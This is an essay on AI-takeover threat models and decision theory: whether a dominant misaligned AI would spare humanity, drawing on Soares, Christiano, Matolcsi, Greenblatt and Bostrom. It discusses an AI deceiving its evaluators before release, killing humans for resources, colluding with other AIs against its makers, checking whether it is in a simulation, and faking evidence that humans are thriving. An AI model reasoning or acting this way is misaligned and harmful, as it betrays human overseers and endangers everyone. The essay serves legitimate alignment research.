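An AI that becomes dominant on Earth will have to decide how to treat humans long before it meets anyone from another star system. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that updateless reasoning gives such an AI no reason to spare humans. He was answering people who expected even an AI that wants only paperclips to leave humanity a few stars, because updateless agents cooperate with each other. Soares replied that an updateless agent does not value cooperation for its own sake. It restrains itself only when someone else's behavior depends on its restraint and the bargain gets it more paperclips.

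### The rock marked "cooperate"

Newcomb's problem is the earlier two-box puzzle with the $1 million box closed, so the agent cannot see whether the predictor has filled it. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Soares changed the problem so that someone fills the closed box or leaves it empty regardless of what the agent will do. The same agent then takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 gains it nothing.

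He made the same point with a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so an updateless agent defects.

Soares allowed one exception. Suppose a tenth of an agent's possible opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with those who would cooperate both with them and with rocks. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3. An agent that cheats rocks gets 5 from a tenth of its opponents and 1 from the others, an average of 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than half of all opponents.

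The exception would protect humans if enough powerful parties punished AIs for exploiting the helpless. Soares doubted that many do. He also thought that these parties should be weighted by how much they have to offer, and that humans who carelessly release an AI give it access to more resources than all the punishers together would offer it to hold back.

### Releasing an AI

Humans are the stronger party for a while, because they can keep an AI switched off or confined. Let a be the chance that they release it if its policy is to leave them a share s of everything, and b the chance if its policy is to take it all. An AI with linear utility then does better by leaving them the share if

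a × (1 − s) > b, or s < (a − b)/a.

The difference a − b is the q of the earlier condition, which is how much the AI's policy changes the way the stronger party treats it. Soares claims that q is close to zero. In his example, humans examine an AI they don't fully understand and think there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe. They release it because an expected quarter of the universe is more than they would get from the next AI. But they would release every AI that looks the same to them, including those that will give them nothing. The AI's policy therefore has no effect on its release, and it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything. An AI might also mislead the people examining it. Soares thought it even more likely that nobody would make a real choice, because competition would push some organisation into releasing the AI anyway.

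The formula seems to leave room for a small request. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources an AI could reach, so a q only slightly above 10⁻²⁴ would make it worth giving up. Soares answered that a superintelligence could become certain enough that the humans' decision had not depended on its policy. He estimated that it would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which it could collect by studying how the humans had actually decided. It would ask whether they would have kept this particular AI confined if it had been going to betray them, not whether humans are generally more likely to release well-meaning AIs.

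An AI that chose its policy in advance could take all this into account. With the policy "spare humans if their decision really depended on my sparing them, and otherwise take everything", it gets any benefit of sparing humans and gives up nothing when there is none. Adopted ignorance therefore does not help humans who failed to check.

Soares also thought that humans who could check whether the AI would honor the bargain would not need it. They would have to understand the AI well enough to know that it would keep its word years later, and that what it intended to deliver was what they wanted. He argued that humans who understood that much could probably build an AI that gave them good things without getting anything in return. This objection is stronger against a bargain for half the universe than against one for boundary respect, because leaving people alone is easier to specify than giving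 them a good future.

Even if humans could check whether an AI would keep its promise to them, another AI could offer it a better deal. A reader of the essay imagined two AIs with linear utility, the first wanting paperclips and a later one wanting staples. The humans will release the first only if it promises them half the universe. If the two AIs can reason about each other's decisions, the second could agree to fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples if the first refuses the humans, so that the second is created instead. Both AIs gain, since the first gets three quarters instead of half and the second gets a quarter instead of nothing. The humans are left out of the deal because they cannot make their choices depend on the second AI's.

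Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky had encouraged the hope Soares criticized. In an old discussion, Yudkowsky had argued that clever players would cooperate with less clever ones, because the less clever ones would foresee a betrayal. Yudkowsky replied that the less clever players he had in mind could still simulate the clever ones accurately. He doubted he had ever said more than that advanced agents coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us".

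### A veil of ignorance for AIs that nobody has built

The same reader applied the veil of ignorance to the AIs themselves. Suppose humans can confine any AI they build, and offer each one a single star, switching it off and trying the next if it refuses. An AI that considers only itself should accept, since one star is better than none. But before any of the AIs that humans might build knows which one it will be, they could all adopt a policy of refusing anything less than half the universe, and of dividing that half among all their goals in proportion to each AI's chance of being built.

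With 1,000 equally likely AIs, accepting the humans' terms gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of one star. Under the common policy, if the humans give in, each goal gets 1/1,000 of half the universe. An AI with linear utility values that share as much as a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping the whole half. An AI with square-root utility values the share about 32 times as much as that chance.

Here the argument from ignorance works against humans. It gives AIs that might be weak a reason to unite against the party that is currently strong, and humans are outside the agreement because they already know their own position. The policy fails if humans would rather have no AI than concede half. The reader thought humans could hold out only if no other laboratory was close behind.

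Another reader placed what hope they had in an updateless theory on which an agent would go back to a point where it did not even know which agent it was. Because it might have turned out to have human values, it would set aside something for them. Rawls's veil of ignorance likewise hides people's values from them. But a different reader objected that an AI that already knows its goals has no incentive to reason from a time before it had any. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was confident he should judge his decisions from something like his state of knowledge in 2012, but found it far from obvious whether to go further back, to a point where he did not know his own values or even basic arithmetic.

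### The price of leaving humans alone

Most of Soares's examples concern large shares of the universe, whereas keeping humans alive on one planet takes very few resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explained why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. Living things contain energy the AI can use, Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light, and humans who had built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it.

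In a reply to that post, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would be willing to spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, almost any reason to spare humans would be enough, including weak arguments from decision theory.

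Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide the winner, so an AI would not slow down for the sake of humans. AIs too weak to control humans by other means might also kill many people while taking over. Another commenter on the post first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover by an AI with the wrong aims would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%.

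Soares replied that he expected one AI to win quickly, which would leave little time for such wars. He did not claim to be highly confident that humans would be denied a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer". He had not thought much about it, because losing the rest of the universe mattered far more to him. Soares and Christiano agree that decision theory won't get humans a large share of the universe, but disagree about how seriously to take a tiny one.

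The small share of resources needed to spare humans does not settle whether the policy protects them, because for an AI with linear utility the size of the share cancels out of the earlier condition. A small share helps only if someone values the spared planet more than the resources given up to spare it. Humans do, and this difference in valuation makes a trade possible.

### Payment from humans who succeeded

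*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposed such a trade. Some humans may solve the alignment problem by learning to build AIs that pursue the aims their makers intend. They would then control a large part of the universe, and could use a little of it to reward AIs that would have spared humans if humans had failed. These rewards would benefit humans who do fail, by giving their AIs a reason to spare them.

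The successful humans would build convincing simulations of civilisations that are about to create advanced AI, and let AIs with the wrong aims take over in them. A simulated AI earns 10 real planets if it stops anyone from building a rival, leaves the humans unharmed, and then changes its own code so that it cannot harm them for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is intelligent enough to work out whether its world is simulated. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth cannot tell either. By sparing humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is simulated.

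As in the argument from ignorance of one's own power, the AI binds itself while it doesn't know whether it is dominant or inside a machine that somebody else controls, and it keeps the rule even after becoming confident that nobody is watching. It promises something close to boundary respect, except that it may interfere as far as necessary to keep humans from wiping themselves out. Matolcsi also thought that nobody would need to tell the AI exactly what humans value. It would have to predict what would please the people running the simulation, much as it had learned to predict what its trainers would reward.

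Soares answered that the simulations add nothing when an AI cares about the world outside them. Such an AI compares the total it might gain with the total it would give up, so it values one accurate prediction rewarded with 10 million planets the same as a million simulations rewarded with 10 planets each. Matolcsi agreed, but kept the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason this way.

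We can therefore return to the earlier condition. Let p be the AI's prior chance of being dominant, so that 1 − p is the chance that humans succeed. Let c be what sparing humans costs the AI and g what successful humans would pay it. An AI with linear utility spares humans if

(1 − p) × q × g > p × c.

Let q be the chance that humans who succeed reward an AI if and only if it would have spared them. In the bargain between two AIs, each risked and protected the same thing, but humans can choose a g much larger than c. The table shows how many planets they must give for each planet spared.

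| Chance that humans succeed | q = 1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| One in 2⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²² |

An offer of ten planets is enough if the AI puts its chance of being dominant below about 91%, or below about 83% if it thinks humans have a 50% chance of breaking their promise. Soares came to agree that, in general, if humans succeed in 1/X of outcomes and spend 1/Y of their resources on the AI's goals, their offer is worth something to the AI whenever 1/(X × Y) exceeds the share of resources needed to keep humans alive.

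Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested X = 100 and Y = 1 million, counting all evolved species and not just humans. The offer is then worth one part in 100 million of a universe, which is 10 to 10,000 times what Christiano estimated the AI would lose by sparing humans. But if sparing humans delayed the AI by a year, the loss could be almost as large as the offer. Matolcsi reports Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach, and allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million if other civilisations are expanding towards us.

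Greenblatt objected that sparing humans sets the AI back most during the takeover and just after it, when the AI is not yet good at predicting what distant humans would do. If humans who succeed know that its early decisions did not depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward it, and q falls towards zero. He thought a well-specified promise made in advance might solve this. Matolcsi conceded that no reward of this size would persuade an AI to take over more slowly, so it might still kill a great many people on the way to power.

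### How likely humans were to succeed

Soares's main objection concerned the last row of the table. Someone might give humans a 20% chance of solving alignment because he doesn't know how hard the problem is, but that doesn't mean humans succeed in 20% of the ways events could unfold from here. Soares compared this to the speed of light. We may think there is a better than one-in-a-billion chance that something can exceed it, but we don't conclude that one photon in a billion does.

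His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a random physical event happens in some branch of the universe. If humans who fail were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, only about one branch in 2⁷⁵ contains humans who can pay. He calculated that those humans would struggle to buy a single star with everything they owned.

Matolcsi asked why the count should start today, since people whose history diverged from ours long ago might also want to save us. Soares agreed that if the count started 50 years ago, fewer than 75 chance events would very likely be enough, because they could change who was born. He added that the further back the branches divide, the more survivors there are, but those survivors have less reason to care about us in particular and more doomed populations to save.

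Greenblatt thought that even recent divergences would be enough. If Soares's own birth lowered the risk of a takeover by only one part in 10 billion, and a single quantum event could have prevented his birth, then that one event would change humanity's chances by vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Matolcsi added that anyone who believed the odds were so extreme should give up on AI safety and work on malaria. Soares said he had not thought in detail about how few events would be enough, and that he works for the possible worlds in which human choices still make a difference.

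How much this matters depends on the AI's prior. A logically updateless AI can reason from a time when it did not know how hard alignment was, so 20% may be the right figure even if it later proves that humans never had a chance. Greenblatt argued that such an AI needs only a reasonable prior, not simulations or branches. An AI that updates on its calculations will use whatever figure it deduces, and a dominant AI is well placed to deduce that its makers were bound to fail.

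A second objection was that the survivors would not know which AI to reward. One AI in a hundred may want paperclips and another gold obelisks, and humans who succeeded never met the AI that would have killed them. One reader assumed that specifying an AI's goals takes 100 bits and calculated that rewarding every possible AI would require more planets than the observable universe has material for. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could choose at random which AI to simulate and reward, with the same frequencies as in reality. An AI with unusual goals would rarely be chosen, but it would also rarely be the one that took over, so its odds would be the same as any other AI's.

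Soares first replied that the survivors could not match the real frequencies closely enough. The two men drafted a bet on the question for a panel of judges, but Soares withdrew the objection before they had settled the terms. He accepted that an AI should take the trade if it cannot find a predictable difference between real AIs and simulated ones. He still thought an alien civilisation was more likely than our own relatives to buy humanity's survival.

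### Offers and threats

In his 2022 essay, Soares rejected another plan that uses simulations. Under this plan, humans would commit to running many copies of the AI if they survived by some miracle, and to giving each copy a low reward unless it had been willing to hand over half the universe. Soares called this a threat and expected an updateless agent to ignore it, since an agent that gives in to threats gives others a reason to make them.

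We can tell an offer from a threat by comparing each outcome with what the AI would have had if the other party had never tried to influence it. An offer leaves the AI at least that well off if it refuses, and better off if it accepts. A threat leaves it worse off if it refuses, and the threatener also loses something by carrying it out. By this test, Matolcsi's proposal is an offer to an AI that wants paperclips. If the AI refuses, it loses nothing it would otherwise have had, because it would not have existed in worlds where humans succeed. He also wanted even the simulated AIs that refuse to be glad they were created, partly for moral reasons and partly to keep the bargain from counting as a threat.

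The same proposal may be a threat to an AI that cares about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies. Suppose such an AI would score 1 by taking over the real world undisturbed and 0.99 by sparing humans there. Humans elsewhere run 999 simulated copies of it, each of which scores 0.9 if it spares humans and 0.1 if it refuses. With the simulations running, the AI averages 0.90 if it spares humans and 0.10 if it refuses, so it seems to have a strong reason to spare them. But both averages are below the 1 it would have had without the simulations, so by the test above, the humans have threatened it. The proposal would be an offer if each simulated copy scored more than 1 for complying and still scored 1 for refusing.

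Matolcsi had hoped to get much more from AIs that care only about their own survival, by making simulated ones more likely to survive the more they conceded. Soares classed such schemes as threats. Greenblatt pointed out that anyone else could make the same demands of such an AI, so humans would be competing with many others for what it had.

Soares's reason for ignoring threats, like his reason for cheating the rock, is about whether the other side's behavior depends on the AI's. If humans would carry out a threat only because it might work, an AI that never gives in makes the threat pointless. If they would carry it out even knowing it would change nothing, the AI can't prevent it by giving in, so it may as well ignore it. He called this a strong guess about which agents an AI will meet. The dispute over commitment races shows why it is no more than a guess, since two parties that each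 refuse to yield may both suffer for it.

The same test applies to the AI, as one reader noticed. An AI that kills humans because it wants their planet isn't threatening anyone, since it would do the same if nobody could pay it. An AI that decided to kill them only to make distant humans pay more for their lives would be committing extortion. If successful humans paid without distinguishing the two cases, they would give other AIs a reason to become extortionists.

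### Whether the successful humans would pay

Humans who succeed have nothing left to fear. Keeping the bargain would save people in outcomes that did not happen to them, but they would have to give up planets they could fill with happy lives. They are in the same position as a dominant AI that has to keep a bargain it would have wanted before it knew it had won, and the trade works only if they keep their side of it.

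Soares doubted that they should, because he thought one large universe could contain more than twice as much good as two small ones. Filling part of a good universe with paperclips would then be a bad trade. Matolcsi replied that many people would give up a few planets to save their friends and children, and he hoped that even a small number of them would be enough. If everyone came to value only the total amount of good, the trade would look bad. He said that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children, but would not give up a billionth of the future to prevent it, do not really care about the children.

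Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now, because he expected to feel less strongly about it a million years after the danger had passed. A commenter doubted that he could, arguing that his future self would treat the promise as an adult treats a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a child's solemn vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune that way. The commenter was not persuaded, because people today lose little by giving up a tiny share of their money, whereas a utilitarian with no needs left might value every unit of resources equally.

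Another commenter advised against any firm commitment, because agreements between parties that cannot communicate might expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi then promised to pay only if no serious new objection appeared and the costs were about what they had seemed in 2024. Another reader thought that an AI unsure whether people would pay would estimate the chance at 50% and still want the deal. In the table, a 50% chance doubles the price.

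### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt proposed that civilisations protect one another before they know how competent they are. Suppose three planets are each about to build advanced AI, each with an even chance that the AI takes over. The inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. They agree that any planet that keeps control of its AI will give resources to the AIs that took over elsewhere, in return for sparing their makers. If the outcomes are independent, everybody survives unless all three AIs take over, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

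Soares compared this to health insurance. Nobody offers a cheap policy to a lifelong smoker with a throat tumour, even if he points out that he would have joined the scheme before anyone knew who was ill. He argued that a competent civilisation can work out that it is competent by thinking a little longer, and will then decline to insure incompetent ones. Greenblatt answered that this is the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. If each planet could learn by thinking that its risk was either almost zero or almost 100%, all three would be better off signing before they found out. Learning the risk first causes the same loss that Hirshleifer found when news arrives before people have bought insurance.

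Soares accepted that an agent should sometimes decide without using what it could work out, but only if the other party gives it at least as much as that knowledge is worth. He thought a civilisation would want a lot in return for ignoring what it could conclude about its own competence, because judging that competence is close to the basic reasoning it needs for everything else. He compared the deal to a contract that is void if you read the small print. He also expected a competent civilisation to have better uses for its insurance budget, such as paying off the AI that its own reckless members would be most likely to build.

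The planets' fates may also not be independent. If the difficulty of alignment alone determines all three outcomes, the planets succeed or fail together, and the agreement leaves each with the same 50% chance as before. Soares thought something close to this was likely. Greenblatt guessed that, even in the worst tenth of the cases in which our world fails, more than one in a thousand civilisations that looked equally competent beforehand would still succeed, and that those few would have enough resources to save the rest. He did not think humans had to work out the terms now, so long as they chose to hand over the resources if they succeeded.

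## From 2023: uncertainty about stronger parties that the AI has not met

An AI that has taken over Earth knows that it is stronger than humans, but it knows much less about everyone else. Older AIs may control distant galaxies, or its whole world may be a simulation run by someone else. In 2023, James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller made this uncertainty part of an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and advises an AI to improve the chances that others will respect its property, "Unless you are certain of your future hegemony". The AI could even be wrong about being the strongest party on Earth, since a group of humans might have built a second AI that shares human values and is hiding.

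### Strongest on Earth, unknown elsewhere

An AI is locally dominant if it can take what anyone nearby has. It is dominant overall if it could do the same to anyone who might ever reach it. In the earlier condition for sparing the weak, p was the AI's chance of being dominant. Suppose the AI is 99.99% sure it can overpower humans, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that something stronger will reach it one day. If it has a single policy for all weaker parties, its p is 0.9, not 0.9999.

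Most earlier versions of the argument needed an AI that knew it had won to decide as if it did not know. In this version, the AI is still uncertain whether stronger parties exist after it has won, so even an updateful AI can take that uncertainty into account. The AI may deduce from physics and engineering that nobody on Earth can stop it, but it cannot deduce who lives in regions of space whose light has not yet reached it.

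A lower p helps humans only if q is above zero, and there is now less reason to expect that it is. When two AIs bargained over sparing each other, each cared how the other would have treated it. For humans to be protected, the stronger party must care how the AI treats a third party. Suppose an older AI spares any AI that would have spared it. It would spare a newcomer that respects other AIs and takes everything from humans, so its policy gives the newcomer a reason to respect AIs but not humans.

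Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that an AI could safely make such an exception. He imagines a player called Dennis in a game where everyone does better if all cooperate. Dennis would like the rule to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But his reasons for exempting himself are no better than anyone else's, so if he acts on them, a player called Dana is more likely to exempt herself too. An AI that ignores humans because they are too weak to matter should likewise expect a much stronger party to ignore it.

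This argument for precommitment works only if the stronger party uses similar reasoning to make its decision. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains that one agent's choice has less bearing on another's as the two become less alike. The AI could also look for an exception that most AIs would accept, such as sparing only superintelligent parties. Every AI benefits from that rule, but it doesn't protect humans.

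### Sparing one's makers

Under a narrower policy, called preserving progenitors, an AI keeps alive the species that built it. Its supporters often start from the "grabby aliens" model of Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which some civilisations expand rapidly through space but are so rare and young that their light has not reached us. If humanity is early, others will probably appear later, and their territories could meet ours in hundreds of millions of years.

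Under the model, future encounters with other civilisations are likely, but those civilisations may not be stronger. Two civilisations that have reached the limits of technology may be close to equals when they meet, and then deterrence protects each of them. A reader of Alexander's story also pointed out that an early AI has more reason to think it is the oldest.

Whether the AI should spare its makers also depends on its decision theory:

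- **Causal:** The AI spares humans only if it expects this to bring about something it wants, such as a later civilisation choosing not to retaliate. If nobody would ever find out, or if humans have stopped being useful, it has no reason to continue.
- **Evidential:** Sparing humans might be good news about how others will treat the AI. But killing them might be evidence that the AI is a ruthless and efficient maximiser, and if ruthless agents tend to survive, that is good news as well. Nobody has data on which AIs survive.
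- **Updateless:** The AI has its strongest reason here, because it can treat its decision about humans as settling what similar AIs do with their own makers.

The updateless verdict leaves a gap, though, because a rule that protects only makers would not protect the AI itself. An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own makers. It gains only if the same reasoning leads a stronger party to spare it, and it is not one of that party's makers.

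Chakrabarti describes one case in which the rule would protect it. Because nothing travels faster than light, an AI cannot closely control the agents that it sends to distant stars. They may develop different goals and become strong enough to harm it. The AI would then be the maker, and would want its creations to follow a norm of sparing their makers. In every other case, the norm has to cover weaker parties in general. (An AI might also spare humans to show observers that it can be trusted, but this concerns its reputation and would matter even among equals.)

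### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls the stronger parties the cosmic host, meaning the entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". They could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists because there are several independent ways for one to exist. We may be in a simulation, in which case somebody runs it. The universe may be infinite, or so large that it almost certainly contains advanced civilisations. It may also be one of many universes. However, he thinks it arguably unlikely that the part of the universe we can observe contains anyone else.

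This distinction matters for p. A stronger party that can never reach the AI cannot take anything from it, so the AI has nothing to insure against from that party. Bostrom describes another way such a party could influence the AI. If the AI cares about what happens in places the party controls, the party can act there according to how it expects the AI to behave. For example, it might make some paperclips in its own galaxies if it predicts that a distant AI will follow its norms. This could give an AI that wants paperclips everywhere a reason to follow those norms, but not an AI that cares only about its own territory.

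Bostrom's main concern is that humans should build an AI that respects the host's norms, and he suggests that it would be wrong to insist on human interests at all costs. He does not claim that the norms would protect humans. He lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per unit of available energy, and more votes for the powerful. If more powerful members get more votes, an AI that has taken over Earth would represent Earth, and humans would have almost no say.

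He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs tended to end up with the same goal, they might welcome another such AI. The AI would then gain more by taking over than by sparing anyone, and q would be negative.

Other possibilities in his paper favour restraint. Bostrom suspects that the host would care less about a new AI's particular goal than about how cooperative it is, which may depend on its decision theory and on how easily resources satisfy it. He says humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similarly concave utility would be a more welcome neighbour and have more reason to want protection.

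*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from 2026, sets out five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first three are that advanced civilisations are rational in a sense we would recognise, can coordinate over vast distances, and care about what happens in the universe at large. The other two are that their preferences give others a reason to comply, and that a superintelligence can discover those preferences. An AI that gave each assumption a 50% chance, given the earlier ones, would give all five together a chance of about 3%.

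The essay also lists scenarios in which powerful civilisations would not care what an AI does to its makers. They might merge into their surroundings, hide for fear of attack, leave others alone to preserve diversity, or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe lets them compute more efficiently. Civilisations like these could lower p while adding nothing to q.

An early experiment in the same essay suggests that taking the host seriously may even make an AI less protective of humans. Language models, playing delegates with different philosophical views, drafted one set of principles for an AI assuming a 10% chance that cosmic norms exist, and another assuming a 90% chance. The second set gave much less weight to human welfare. The models then answered 30 moral dilemmas under these principles. Gemini 3 Pro moved furthest towards the host's side under the second set, while Claude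 Opus 4.5 kept favouring humans and GPT-5.1 mostly tried to reduce suffering. Language models also wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction and other stories, and nothing was at stake for the models that answered. The result is therefore better evidence of how models interpret the idea of a cosmic host than of what a dominant AI would do.

### Simulators

Unlike a distant civilisation, a simulator already has complete power over the AI. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the idea of using possible simulators to make an AI behave goes back at least to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. It later appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* proposes deliberately making an AI suspect that it is in a simulation. It argues that an AI that might be in a simulation with an unknown number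 of levels, possibly one testing its benevolence, should always behave as if an unseen peer controls it.

These simulators are strangers to the AI, unlike the surviving humans who would promise it planets in return for mercy. Soares doubts that an AI would mistake a human simulation for the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run, and the AI could check by solving problems that need enormous amounts of it. This is a good argument against human simulators, but it does not rule out a simulator with far more resources than the AI, though Soares thinks that few copies of our situation are simulated.

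If he is wrong, the possibility that we live in a simulation could lower p more than the possibility of aliens does. Bostrom used to put the chance of a simulation at 20% to 30%. For an AI that accepted the lower figure and expected no other stronger party, p would be 0.8.

For a linear AI, the calculation is the same as for offers from surviving humans. If the AI puts its chance of being simulated at 20% and q at one in a thousand, the simulator must offer more than 4,000 times the resources the AI would give up by sparing humans. This can still be a small amount. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the simulator has to offer just over four millionths of them.

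### Why anyone would reward kindness to humans

The calculation assumes that simulators reward restraint. Soares asks why they would not instead reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He thinks people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well. His question matters for q because q is a difference between two probabilities. If 2% of simulators reward AIs that spare humans and another 2% give the same reward to AIs that kill them, q is zero, however likely the simulation is.

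One reply is that killing humans is irreversible and sparing them is not, so an AI that is unsure what stronger parties want should wait. This gives the AI a reason to delay only if it expects to learn more and loses little by waiting. It could also keep its options open using fewer resources. Soares suggests that a paperclip-making AI might scan human brains and store the scans in case it meets aliens who want to buy them. The aliens might then give the humans somewhere to live. That would preserve people in a sense, but only after the AI had violated every boundary they had.

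A better reply is that evolved species that survived building AI would have an obvious reason to want other evolved species spared, while it is harder to think of anyone who would want them dead for its own sake. Chakrabarti adds that some civilisations might have special ties to us. If life spread between planets long ago, some aliens may be our distant relatives. These suggestions are speculative, but together they make it more plausible that q is above zero than below it.

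Soares also objects to relying on kind aliens because they would use their resources where they achieve the most. Civilisations in other universes that want people to flourish can achieve this with the fewest resources where an AI already shares that aim. They would have to give more to a paperclip maker in exchange for kindness. Their limited concern for us would also have to compete with everything else they might care about. The objection is strongest against hopes of a large share of the universe and weaker for a single planet, which the AI would lose little by giving up.

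Oesterheld's argument suggests that we could still have reason to cooperate even if most stronger parties were indifferent. Suppose that our reasoning doesn't affect 99.99% of agents, and that our cooperating makes each of the rest 1% more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, our decision goes together with 10 million more agents cooperating.

But this total matters only to an agent that cares what happens everywhere. An AI that worries about losing its own territory will face only one or a few stronger parties. With Oesterheld's figures, the chance that such a party reasons similarly is one in ten thousand, and in that case the AI's choice makes a difference of 1%. That puts q at one in a million, however many agents there are. Oesterheld's cooperators also serve a weighted sum of one another's goals, so they would benefit humans only if enough of them care about humans.

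### What share the AI might leave

Suppose an AI puts its chance of overall dominance at 99%, and q is one in a thousand. Nobody has measured q, so this value only illustrates the size of the effect. In the earlier condition, with square-root utility and s as the weaker party's share, the AI's expected gain from sparing humans is 0.00001 × √s and its expected loss is about 0.495 × s. The AI would therefore leave humans up to about four parts in ten billion of its resources.

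This is within the range that Christiano gave for what an AI would give up by sparing humans. By Ord's calculation, it is also about what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion for two years. So the AI might leave Earth alone if it lost little by doing so, but not if it had to slow down for long. The result also depends on the square root. For an AI that values its first unit of resources k times as much as its last, k would have to exceed 99,000 before it left humans anything.

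The earlier condition may ask too much, however, because it assumes that a stronger party would leave the AI only the same tiny share s. A party that respected boundaries would leave the AI everything it held. The AI would then be protecting all its territory by giving up a sliver, and a linear AI should spare humans if roughly

p × s < (1 − p) × q.

The table compares the largest shares that the AI would leave, with p at 0.99.

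| q | Utility | If a stronger party would leave the AI the same share | If it would leave the AI everything it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | Linear | nothing | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One in a thousand | Square root | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One in a million | Linear | nothing | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in a million | Square root | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Every share in the last column is more than enough for humans to keep one planet, and even a linear AI would leave it. But the stronger party may reason the same way about a party stronger than itself. If the stronger party is linear and has the same p and q of one in a thousand, it will spare the AI only if the AI holds less than about a hundred-thousandth of what it holds. The last column therefore applies to an AI that would be tiny beside the party it fears, and an AI facing a rival ten times its size would gain no such protection.

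### Preserved in name only

An AI could satisfy a rule about preserving its makers by keeping a few humans in an enclosure. Those humans might have no say in their lives, and some people would think such a future worse than extinction. Respecting their boundaries requires much more. Oesterheld's point about Dennis applies here too. An AI that keeps a handful of humans as specimens should expect, at best, that a stronger party would keep a few copies of it, so an AI that wants to be left alone has a reason to leave others alone.

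The AI might also kill everyone and fake evidence that they were thriving. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that civilisations separated by light years may be able to verify little beyond the edges of each other's territory. Earth would lie deep inside the AI's territory. Supporters of preserving progenitors answer that an AI with nothing to hide could welcome inspectors and keep durable records, but they admit that this is one of their weaker arguments. Faked evidence would not fool simulators, who can look at whatever they like, or a party that predicts the AI's conduct from how it reasons.

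The AI's uncertainty may not last. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation might lose. He compares this to choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose that a linear AI, protecting everything it holds, starts with p at 0.99 and q at one in a thousand. After exploring for a million years without meeting a rival, it raises p to 0.9999. If it is updateful, the share it would leave humans falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. An updateless AI would keep to the share it chose under its prior. Exploration provides little evidence about simulators, though, so an AI that took them seriously might never raise p that far.

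Meeting a stronger party could settle the question faster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, which would let the AI find out whether the other party cares about humans. The AI might refuse to open its own mind in return, because this could reveal weaknesses to a party of unknown strength. But if it learned that the other party was indifferent to humans, q would fall to zero, and an updateful AI would lose this reason to spare them.
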